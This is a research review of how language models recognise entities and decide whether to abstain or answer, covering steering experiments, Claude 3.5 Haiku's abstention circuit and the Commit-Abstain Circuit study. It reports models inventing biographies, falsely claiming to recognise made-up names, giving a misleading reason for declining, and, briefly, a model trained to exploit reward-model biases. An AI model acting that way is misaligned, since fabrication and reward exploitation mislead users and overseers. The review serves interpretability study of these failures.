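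Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised abstention to almost 100% for every type of entity and made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature lowered abstention only slightly, but the effect was striking in some cases. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but the model with the strengthened feature answered it with invented details.

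The researchers also removed the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and abstention fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and strengthening the known-entity feature in Llama did not lower abstention.

One possible reason for the asymmetry is that strengthening the known-entity feature leaves the unknown-entity feature active, which may still be enough to make the model abstain. Removing the unknown-entity direction has a much larger effect, which fits this explanation.

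Brzezinka steered Gemma 4 12B along the difference between its average activity for known athletes and for unfamiliar ones. Moving toward the known side makes a name look more familiar and less unfamiliar at once. Steering toward the unfamiliar side raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, while steering toward the known side lowered abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Random directions of the same size never produced an abstention and often produced broken text. The experiment covered only one model and 42 athletes in each group. It also steered the model at every position as it wrote, so it doesn't show how the model decides without intervention.

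### The problem with strong steering

The Gemma 2 experiment used the very large steering strengths mentioned earlier, between 400 and 550. Stronger steering did not always lead to more abstention. For example, when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model replied "Berlin, Germany", although he counts as unknown to it. At a strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find a player of that name. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 it produced an instruction to associate "Leo Barnhart" with baseball.

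Che and Li tested whether the features have the same effect at strengths that occur naturally. They first repeated the original steering, with a strength of 400, on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%. This is below the original figure of almost 100%, but they used different questions and had a language model classify the replies.

They then used 400 new questions to test the effect of setting the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to the value reached in the original steering, which is higher than any it takes naturally, raised abstention by 12 points. That is still far below the 46 points in the first test, which suggests that much of the original effect came from steering the tokens after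 the name.

A further test exchanged feature values between matched questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Che and Li measured what share of the natural difference in abstention each exchange carried over:

share = (abstention on known entities after the exchange − abstention on known entities before) / (abstention on unknown entities − abstention on known entities)

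Across 148 pairs of questions, each with one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, the natural difference was 27.7 percentage points. Setting the unknown-entity feature in the known-entity questions to its value in their partners reproduced 12% of that difference, or about 3.4 points. The reverse swap, made in the unknown-entity questions, removed 7% of it. The same two swaps with the known-entity feature reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with so few pairs the test could have missed a moderate effect.

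The known-entity feature did no better in a test of recall. Across 500 pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the feature's value recovered none.

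These results are a serious problem for the idea that either feature works as a switch, but they are compatible with recognition mattering more broadly. Che and Li found larger effects when they exchanged positions along the direction between average known and average unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, the exchange transferred 27% of the natural difference and the reverse exchange removed 61%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 89% and 7%. Llama's pattern may mean that other components compensate when the direction changes at one token, much as backup routes do in factual recall.

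### Turning down the search for attributes

The earlier account of recall did not explain what stops the last step, extraction, from producing some sport for Michael Batkin. Ferrando and colleagues offer a partial answer. They found attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that carry attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these heads promoted words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". For the song "Boombastic", they promoted "reggae" and "Jamaican".

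These heads attend much more to known names than to unknown ones. How much a head attends to a token depends on how well a "query" computed at the current position matches a "key" computed from that token's vector. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the vector of a name's last token changes the key. When the researchers did this, the heads attended less to the name, even if it was a known one. Strengthening the known-entity feature made them attend to it more.

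They compared the average change in attention across many heads with the changes produced by ten random features, this time at a strength of 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. The unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten random features in Gemma 2 2B, all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B reduced it more than nine. The known-entity feature increased attention more than all ten random features in both Gemma models and more than seven in Llama.

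Weaker attention to the name would leave the model with less information about the person, but it wouldn't make the model respond that it doesn't know. The next section covers a circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from recognition of a name to the decision to decline.

### Signs of uncertainty

A model can recognise a name and still not know the requested fact, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers. They used assistant models, dropped every question the model declined to answer, and recorded the model's activity just before it began to answer the rest. They scored each feature by taking the difference between its average activity before correct answers and before wrong ones, then dividing by the standard error of that difference. They again kept the features that worked best across all types of entity.

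The best feature in Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it activates on passages about missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a patient whose condition nobody has disclosed. The researchers left out basketball players because the model declined almost every question about them. They found similar features in Gemma 2 9B. A later section covers probes trained to detect wrong answers.

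### Reusing a mechanism from the base model

Ferrando and colleagues found the recognition features in the base model, using autoencoders trained on its activity on pre-training text. Developers teach abstention later, during assistant training. The researchers note that Google's technical report on Gemma 2 mentions examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. Yet directions found in the base model changed how often the assistant model abstained. The researchers take this as evidence that assistant training connected abstention to an existing recognition mechanism instead of building a new one.

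This seems plausible, since a base model already benefits from distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar names when it predicts text. The steering results alone are weak evidence for it, because such large additions to the model's activity could affect abstention through routes the model doesn't normally use. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights gives better evidence, since it adds nothing to that activity.

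Some models register familiarity but never abstain, which also suggests that the two develop separately. In the tests by Brzezinka, Bielik 11B, Qwen3 14B and PLLuM 12B (another model adapted to Polish) never declined in 1,600 answers each, a quarter of them about invented people and places. Probes could still tell the real names from the invented ones. Gemma 4 12B declined 52–64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time on real cities. Assistant training evidently affects both whether and when a model acts on unfamiliarity.

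### Recognition across languages

The original experiments were in English. Brzezinka tested whether a probe trained on questions beginning with the Polish "Kim jest" would work on questions beginning "Who is", and the reverse. Across six Bielik and Gemma 4 models, the probes kept 96–101% of their original AUROC. When the test used entities absent from the probe's training data, Bielik's probes kept 98–100%, but Gemma 4's kept only 74–93%. This shows that the signal persists when the question changes language, but the names stayed the same, so it doesn't show that a model recognises a name written in another script.

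An informal 2026 experiment on the Gemma 2 2B base model also varied the script, comparing English with Arabic. It used thousands of transcoder features rather than the two recognition features. In English, boosting the features specific to Michael Jordan to twice their normal strength made "basketball" the most likely continuation for the unknown name Michael Batkin. The equivalent boost in Arabic worked at normal strength but stopped working at twice that. The features specific to Jordan must include some for basketball itself, so the result is little evidence about recognition. The narrower range of effective strengths in Arabic may also not hold for other names.

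The language of the question seems to matter less to how models behave. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about various people and things, and gave credit only for specific facts that the question didn't reveal. When they asked about a subset of 240 in Chinese, each group's recognition rate changed by at most four percentage points.

### Claiming to know invented names

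A model that has a recognition signal can still misreport what it recognises. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions of the form "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature on known names made the model lean less towards "Yes", and strengthening the known-entity feature on unknown names made it lean slightly more towards "Yes".

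More recent models make the same mistake. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models nearly 5,000 names, one at a time. They asked whether the models recognised each name as a specific real person and told them not to guess. Some names belonged to 995 public figures, and the rest were controls, including invented names matched to each figure by region and gender.

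| Model | Claimed to recognise public figures | Claimed to recognise invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made far fewer false claims but also failed to recognise more of the public figures, so part of its advantage may come from a stricter standard for answering yes. The false-recognition rates are probably somewhat too high for all three models, because Wang and Song checked the invented names only against people with Wikidata entries linked to at least ten pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites. Some of the names may therefore belong to real but less prominent people whom a model has encountered.

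Models seem to do better when they compare two names. Li and Shi, whose experiments an AI agent carried out, asked models which of two names they recognised better, and the models almost never chose an invented name over one they knew. Their choices otherwise followed the names' general fame, and were almost unrelated to how well the particular model had done on the names it knew. Together with Gemma's bias towards "Yes", this suggests that models can often rank a familiar name above an invented one, but that their threshold for claiming to recognise a name is too low.

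## How does recognition switch a model from abstaining to answering?

For a model to say it lacks information about an unfamiliar name, something has to connect its recognition that the name is unfamiliar to its reply. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to do this. Haiku seems to abstain by default and answer when it detects a familiar name.

The circuit has three main groups of features, which the researchers named after their apparent roles.

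| Group | When it is active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't answer" | The assistant lacks the information to reply, or questions the user's premise | Promotes an apology |
| "Unknown name" | A name appears and nothing marks it as familiar | Promotes "can't answer" |
| "Known answer" and "known entity" | The user asks about something the model probably knows | Inhibits both of the other groups |

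These labels are rough. The texts that activate the "unknown name" features show only that they respond to last names. The researchers inferred from the features' place in the circuit that they mark unfamiliar names. A later section compares these features with Haiku's features for harmful requests.

### Abstaining by default

The attribution graph for the question about Michael Batkin's sport shows what led Haiku to output "I", the first token of its apology. Two pathways compete. In one, features related to sport activate features that promote the name of a sport. In the other, features that are active in all kinds of dialogue activate the "can't answer" features. Batkin's name also pushes the model to abstain, because its tokens and a general feature for first names activate the "unknown name" features, which promote "can't answer" too.

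The researchers describe the sport pathway as "outvoted". Haiku gave "I" a probability of 99.7%, while "Chess", the most likely sport, had 0.01%. The sport pathway is therefore active even for an unknown name, but a separate pathway overrides it.

The main evidence that abstention is the default is a connection from the dialogue features to the "can't answer" features that doesn't depend on what the user asks. Lindsey and colleagues write that this "suggests" the "can't answer" features are active by default in any dialogue. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, presents this as an established finding about any question. Graphs for a few questions about people can't establish that much, and they don't show whether a request for a poem or a sum has to overcome the same default.

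Haiku guessed pickleball for Batkin when the dialogue formatting was missing, which fits the idea that the default is tied to dialogue. But the wording changed too, and a sport is a much more likely continuation of "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" than of a question, so the formatting may not explain the whole difference.

Lindsey and colleagues found a clearer example of a feature tied to dialogue in another model, which Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score a model's replies. A feature representing those biases was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as dialogue, but on only one of them without the formatting. Assistant training can evidently make a feature depend on the dialogue format. Counting how often Haiku's "can't answer" features are active with and without that format would test the default more directly than an attribution graph for one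 question.

### How a familiar name suppresses abstention

When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, the "can't answer" features were inactive or only weakly active. The graph shows that features specific to Michael Jordan inhibit the "can't answer" features directly. They also activate the "known answer" and "known entity" features, which in turn inhibit the "can't answer" features.

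The answer comes from other pathways. The word "sport" promotes sports in general, as it did for Batkin, and the Jordan features promote basketball in particular. Recognising Jordan therefore both supplies the answer and suppresses the apology that would otherwise replace it. Haiku gave "Basketball" a probability of 99.9%.

A simple sum shows how these influences combine. In an attribution graph, the arrows leading into a feature add up, so that roughly

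input to "can't answer" = dialogue format + unknown name − known answer

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the dialogue format adds 3 to the input of the "can't answer" features, the "unknown name" features add 4, and weakly active "known answer" features subtract 1. The total is 6, so the "can't answer" features are strongly active. If the "known answer" features become more active, they might subtract 4 instead. They also inhibit the "unknown name" features, whose contribution might fall from 4 to 1. The total is then 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, and the "can't answer" features switch off. Because the "known answer" features act both directly and through the "unknown name" features, a moderate increase in their activity can have a large effect on whether the model abstains.

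The "known answer" features were active on Batkin at 28% of their level on Jordan, yet the model still abstained. Some recognition is evidently not enough to make the model answer, so the circuit seems to weigh the evidence for familiarity against a default of abstaining.

### Testing the circuit

These graphs describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by intervening in Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to a multiple of its baseline activity and recorded the most likely first words of the reply. A negative multiple goes further than switching a feature off, because a feature's activity never normally falls below zero.

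| Name | Intervention | Most likely first words |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I" 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5 times | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, hockey 9%, "I" 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20 times | Chess 88%, soccer 2%, hockey 2% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10 times | Chess 39%, tennis 11.5%, hockey 7% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20 times | Words such as "Hypothetical", "Playoffs" and "Underspecified" 91%, "No" 5% |
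| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20 times | "I" 54%, basketball 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20 times | Basketball 99% |

The Batkin results support the circuit well. Activating the "known answer" features, or inhibiting either of the other groups, made Haiku name a sport for someone it had no information about. The researchers call the choice of sport "seemingly random", but Anthropic's summary reports that Haiku named chess quite consistently. The probabilities fit the summary better, since chess came first after all three interventions. It was also the most likely sport before any intervention, at 0.01%. The interventions therefore seem to have exposed an existing preference, as one would expect if they removed a competing pathway and left the sport pathway alone.

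The Jordan results are less clear. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features, "Basketball" disappeared from the top outputs. Those outputs included "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty, but also "Playoffs", which doesn't, and the usual "I" was missing. Such a strong intervention may have disrupted the model in other ways. Activating the "can't answer" features worked better and made an apology the most likely reply, although basketball still had about a third of the probability.

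The researchers report that activating the "unknown name" features on Jordan did not produce an abstention at any strength before the model broke down. At 20 times the baseline, the "can't answer" features remained nearly inactive, so the first group seems to have failed to activate the second, perhaps because the "known answer" features were still fully active and suppressing abstention. By contrast, Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B decline a question about a well-known basketball player by strengthening its unknown-entity feature. The two models may differ, or the features may not be close equivalents.

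Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity, and take this as a sign that they had identified only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's results also call for caution, because a recognition feature in Gemma 2 2B had a large effect at an extreme strength but almost none at a natural one. A similar test on Haiku would show how much these groups of features contribute when nobody intervenes.

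### Batson and Karpathy

The same circuit can help explain a fabrication that occurred without any intervention. Haiku abstained when the researchers asked it to name one paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors. It apologised and replied that it couldn't confidently name one. The graph for this prompt resembled the Batkin graph, with dialogue features and two apparent "unknown name" features promoting "can't answer". None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active.

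The reply changed gradually as those features were activated more strongly. At five times the baseline, Haiku no longer opened with an apology. It described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers, but said it could not confidently cite a title without further research. At 15 times, it described him as an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", an invented work about ethical decisions in business.

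Under the weaker intervention, the model began to answer and then abstained mid-sentence. The first token often shows whether Haiku will abstain, but Haiku can still abstain later, so a graph drawn for that token can miss a later decision to withhold a specific claim.

The researchers then asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write. The guess was plausible because Karpathy is known for deep learning. The researchers wanted to explain why the model guessed here when it had abstained about Batson.

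Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly than on Jordan's. They inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited these "known" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and with strong enough inhibition Haiku declined to name a paper.

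Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it could not recall a paper by him. Anthropic's summary describes such misfires as cases where the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description doesn't quite fit Karpathy, since Haiku evidently associated him with deep learning. Having a good deal of information about a person may make such errors more likely, because it activates the features that suppress abstention without supplying the requested fact.

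The explanation is plausible, but the intervention supports it only moderately. Inhibiting the "known answer" features stopped Haiku from giving a wrong answer about Karpathy, but it also stopped Haiku from giving its correct answer about Jordan. This shows that the features help the model answer, but not that they were active by mistake for Karpathy. Showing that would also require evidence that Haiku lacked the information. A single wrong reply is weak evidence, because Haiku might have known one of Karpathy's papers and still retrieved the wrong title. Gekhman and colleagues, by comparison, classified a fact as unknown only if every one of many replies was wrong.

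The induced abstention was also oddly worded. Haiku replied that it needed more context about which papers the user meant, and that Karpathy had written many influential ones. The question was clear, since any of his papers would have answered it. The intervention stopped the fabrication, but the reply gave a misleading reason for declining and didn't mention that the model lacked a title.

### Knowing the person and knowing the fact

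The Karpathy case illustrates the difference between recognising a name and knowing the fact the user asked for. A switch that responded only to names would let the model answer a question about Jordan's dentist as readily as one about his sport. It would work well for the facts people usually ask about famous people, but badly for obscure ones.

Haiku's circuit may be more discriminating than that. Lindsey and colleagues note that the "known answer" features seem to be quite general, responding to more than familiar names. They do not know how the model determines whether it has an answer. It might check for the specific fact in some way, or make a plausible guess about what it is likely to know, based on who or what the question is about. They describe the circuit as a possible basis for a simple form of metacognition, or knowledge about one's own knowledge, but say it is unclear whether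 it does more than make such a guess.

The Karpathy case makes the second possibility more likely, at least for that question. The researchers suggest that the circuit that determines whether the model knows an answer may be separate from the circuit that computes the answer. If so, the two can give conflicting results. The timing would make this worse, because Haiku's reply began "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", which committed the model to giving a title before it had to produce one.

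*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes fabrications that draw on what a model associates with the subject from those that have little connection to it. The researchers fine-tuned models to abstain using 1,000 examples of the unconnected kind and 1,000 correct answers that they left unchanged. The models then abstained on only 28% of new questions that led to errors based on association. Training on association-based errors instead raised the figure to just 33%. The researchers attribute this to the internal states behind these errors, which differ from subject to subject and so leave no common pattern for the model to learn. The Karpathy error looks like one of this kind, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism caused it.

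### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why Haiku's attention heads passed on some information about Batkin and not something else. Ferrando and colleagues found that an unknown-entity feature can reduce attention to a name in Gemma 2 2B. If Haiku does something similar, the graph leaves out part of the switch between abstaining and answering. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since developed a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and to include these explanations in attribution graphs.

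Suppressed features are also easy to miss, because a graph normally includes only active features. The features that explain why Haiku did not abstain about Jordan would therefore be missing from the Jordan graph. The researchers knew to include the "can't answer" features because they had seen them active on Batkin. They would have had no such clue about a feature that was suppressed in both cases.

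The interventions compensate for some of these gaps, but some of their results are more informative than others. The researchers' procedure guarantees that changes in features before a chosen layer match the direct effects that the graph predicts. A fall in "can't answer" activity after an increase in "known answer" activity may therefore result partly from the procedure itself. The researchers give more weight to changes in the model's output, such as its switch from apologizing to naming chess. Those changes are evidence that the groups of features can affect abstention, but they can't confirm every connection in the diagram.

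The detailed evidence also comes from very short English questions about four people. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and warn that their selection favors prompts on which their tools worked. They don't estimate how many of Haiku's abstentions depend on this circuit, or how many of its fabrications come from a misfire like the one they propose for Karpathy.

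### Other models

No one appears to have published a replication of the whole circuit, either in an open model or in a Claude model newer than 3.5 Haiku. Outside researchers can't repeat the interventions on Haiku because its weights aren't public, but they can look for a similar circuit in other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced software for drawing attribution graphs on popular open models. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a different, simpler behaviour.

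The closest independent evidence comes from the work on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, where recognition features also affected abstention. It supports a link between familiarity and answering, but it doesn't show that dialogue formatting turns abstention on by default or that familiar names then inhibit it. The informal experiment that made "basketball" the most likely continuation for Batkin doesn't show this either, because it used a base model, which has had no assistant training that could create such a default.

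Other models may not share Haiku's default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model declined 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things, while a Qwen model declined 1.7%. These figures describe only behaviour, so they can't rule out a default that other components usually override. But Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used a different method on ten open models and found almost the reverse order. Earlier layers pushed towards answering, and a later correction was often too weak.

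## Why do models answer when they show internal signs that they cannot?

In the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model with no answer abstains unless something suppresses the abstention. Nguyen and colleagues instead started from the observation that assistant models often answer unanswerable questions, even though other researchers had already found signs of unanswerability in the models' internal activity. They call this "unsupported commitment" and argue that it is a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the model has the relevant information but doesn't act on it.

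### The commit-abstain margin

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues divided the vocabulary into two sets. The abstaining set contains 17 tokens that commonly open an abstention, such as "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". Every other token counts as answering. The commit-abstain margin for a prompt *x* is the highest score of any answering token minus the highest score of any abstaining token:

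Δ(*x*) = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*a*)

Here *c* is the top answering token, *a* is the top abstaining token and *z* is the score. The models always picked the most likely token, so a positive margin means the reply opened with an answering token. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions were replies that started as answers but ended as abstentions.

In the paper's main example, Qwen 3.5 4B answered an unanswerable question. Its best answering token scored 3.25 higher than its best abstaining token, a margin that made the answering token about 26 times as likely (*e*^3.25 ≈ 26).

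The margin is useful because it splits into parts. A token's score is the dot product of the final residual stream vector with an output vector *u* for that token, plus a constant. That vector is a sum of the components' outputs, so the margin is a sum too:

Δ(*x*) = *κ*(*x*) + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

Each *v* is the contribution of one attention head or MLP sublayer, calculated as the dot product of its output with *u*(*c*) − *u*(*a*), and *κ* is the remainder. A positive contribution pushes the model towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining.

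For the Qwen question, earlier layers raised the margin and later layers lowered it, but not enough to make the model abstain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *κ* was 0.25, the earlier layers added 7 and the later layers subtracted 4. The margin would be 0.25 + 7 − 4 = 3.25, and the later layers would have had to subtract more than 7.25 for the model to abstain.

These contributions include only a component's direct effect on the output. If an early attention head affects the output through a later MLP sublayer, that effect appears under the MLP sublayer.

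### Results on ten models

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten assistant models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They took 1,000 questions, half of them answerable, from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things nobody knows yet, such as open research problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that seems to contain the answer but doesn't. Those in MuSiQue require several documents, one of which is missing.

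The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

The models made the opposite mistake about as often. Averaged over the same ten models, the margin favoured abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards abstaining on 74% of the answerable MuSiQue questions and towards answering on under 2% of the unanswerable ones.

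The AUROC also gives limited support to the claim that these are failures of control. It shows that unanswerable questions tend to have lower margins, so the model's activity carries some information about answerability. But that information could be missing for the 27% of questions that the models went on to answer. To show that a model answered despite having this information, researchers would need to find a sign of unanswerability in its activity on those questions.

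### Finding the components by gating

To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method from *Causal Head Gating* (2025). They attached a gate to each candidate component, which scales its output by a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and left the model's weights unchanged. The procedure has three steps:

1. Tune all the gates together so that the margin rises on answerable questions and falls on unanswerable ones.
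2. Starting from those settings, continue tuning with added pressure to open every gate. A component whose gate stays below 0.5 anyway is "abstention-promoting".
3. Return to the settings from step 1 and continue with pressure to close every gate. A component whose gate stays above 0.5 is "commitment-promoting".

If a component's gate follows the pressure both times, the component makes little difference. The researchers repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it received the same label in at least eight of the ten runs. They call the components they kept the Commit-Abstain Circuit. The circuit contains 16 to 64 components per model, or 2.0% to 11.8% of the model's heads and MLP sublayers, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit's contributions alone gave the margin the right sign in 88% of cases.

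Nguyen and colleagues added up the contributions layer by layer and compared unanswerable questions that a model answered with ones on which it abstained. The running total rose in both cases until about 80% of the way through the network. It then fell sharply when the model abstained, but kept rising until about 90% when the model answered. So there is early pressure to answer in both cases, and whether the model abstains depends on the late correction.

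The labelled components follow this pattern less clearly. The researchers write that in all ten models, more than twice as many commitment-promoting as abstention-promoting components appear by 60–70% of the network's depth. But their figures for individual models show a ratio below two at 60% depth in six of the ten, though always above one. In Gemma 3 4B, the abstention-promoting components appeared on average only 2% of the network's depth later than the commitment-promoting ones, compared with 13–14% in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B.

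The details vary, as two published cases show. In one, Llama 3.2 3B received a KUQ question about whether data sharing and simple tools could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The margin was +7.94, and a single MLP sublayer in layer 19 contributed +8.27. Without that contribution, and with everything else unchanged, the margin would have been −0.33. In the other case, Ministral 3 3B read a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and was asked, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" The circuit's margin was −5.22, well on the abstaining side, but the full margin was +1.37. Components outside the circuit must have added 6.59, so the pressure to answer doesn't always come from within the circuit.

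Also, neither reply was clearly a fabrication. Llama replied that data sharing and patient engagement can improve monitoring, which is reasonable even if the research question remains open. Ministral replied "Labour's key figures did not return", which corrects the false premise and would probably have counted as an abstention in the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues.

### Removing and amplifying components

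Removing the commitment-promoting components made models answer more often, when it should have made them abstain more often if the labels mean what they appear to mean. On average, models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions, and from answering to abstaining on 3.4%. Every model except Gemma 3 4B shifted towards answering.

Removing the abstention-promoting components also made models answer more on average, as expected (17.1% against 7.8%). But Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini account for more than half of that average, and in four of the models more questions switched to abstaining.

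Nguyen and colleagues explain the awkward result by proposing that the two groups of components have different roles. Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing equally many random components. In Qwen 3.5 4B it fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. They conclude that these components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. Removing the abstention-promoting components hardly changed the ranking of questions (AUROC fell by 0.03) and mostly moved the margins of borderline cases across zero.

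This explains why the models made more mistakes, but a collapsed distinction could just as well lead them to abstain on everything. The way the gating method assigns labels may be part of the reason they answered instead. Whether tuning opens or closes a gate depends on a difference:

diff = average contribution on answerable questions − average contribution on unanswerable questions

A component is usually labelled "commitment-promoting" if its difference is positive and "abstention-promoting" if it is negative. The researchers give the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but counts as abstention-promoting because its difference is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2.

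Conversely, a component can count as commitment-promoting even though its main effect is to make the model abstain when it should. For example, a component that contributes −0.2 on answerable questions and −2.0 on unanswerable ones has a difference of +1.8, but removing it would make the model answer more. *Causal Head Gating* uses terms that are less misleading here, calling components "facilitating" if their gates stay open and "interfering" if their gates stay closed. In those terms, Nguyen and colleagues removed the facilitating components, which help a model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the model got worse at telling them apart.

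But amplifying the components had the effects their labels implied. Multiplying the output of commitment-promoting components by three reduced false abstentions from 32% to 21% of answerable questions and raised unsupported answers from 30% to 42% of unanswerable ones. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components instead reduced unsupported answers to 20% and raised false abstentions to 42%. Models therefore answered more both when the commitment-promoting components were amplified and when they were removed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one group simply promotes answering and the other suppresses it.

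The two token sets may also confound the results. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining, so if an intervention scrambles the model's output, its top token will almost certainly count as an answer. This could explain part of the shift after removal, as well as the results of multiplying component outputs by 10 to 1,000. Strongly amplifying commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated false abstentions, but amplifying abstention-promoting components by a factor of 1,000 left the rate of unsupported answers within about two percentage points of its original level in eight of the ten models. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the corrective signal is inherently weak, but general disruption would produce much the same asymmetry. Amplifying random components by the same factors would help distinguish the two explanations.

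### A classifier built on the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the circuit's contributions to predict whether a question is answerable. The system abstains if the predicted probability is too low. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, it made the correct decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% when following the sign of the margin. It wrongly abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%.

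The choice of components mattered, since the same kind of network trained on random components outside the circuit was right only 69.4% of the time on average. A simple weighted sum of the circuit's contributions was right 79.8% of the time, nearly as often as the network trained on the circuit. HaMI, an earlier method that uses a model's full activity instead of selected components, also came close, at 79.2%. The extra information is therefore fairly easy to extract from the model, and the circuit is one good place to find it.

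The average hides large differences between the benchmarks. The paper's accuracy and recall figures imply the following error rates, averaged over the ten models.

| Benchmark | False abstentions, margin alone | False abstentions, classifier | Unsupported answers, margin alone | Unsupported answers, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 24% | 7% | 35% | 8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 25% | 12% | 42% | 39% |
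| MuSiQue | 47% | 19% | 12% | 26% |

On KUQ, the classifier caught most of the questions that the models would have answered without support. This supports the control account, because the classifier found a sign of unanswerability in the models' activity on those particular questions. On SQuAD 2.0 it hardly reduced unsupported answers, and on MuSiQue it more than doubled them, though it also made false abstentions far less common. When the gap in the supplied text was subtle, the models may not have noticed it.

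The classifier also improved decisions on HotpotQA and SelfAware, two benchmarks it was not trained on, by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The average includes results from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, for which the researchers located a separate circuit and trained a classifier in the same way.

### Is it really a sign of unanswerability?

An informal study from 2026 reports a particularly wide gap between a model's internal activity and its behaviour. Its author gave Llama 3.1 8B the 3,369 questions in SelfAware, about 70% of which come from ordinary question-answering benchmarks. The rest have no definite answer because they are, for example, subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe on the residual stream at the end of the prompt distinguished the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% by about layer 15 of 32. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the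 two kinds, so always picking the larger one scores 50%.) Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. A probe that predicted whether the model would correctly abstain reached only 74.1%.

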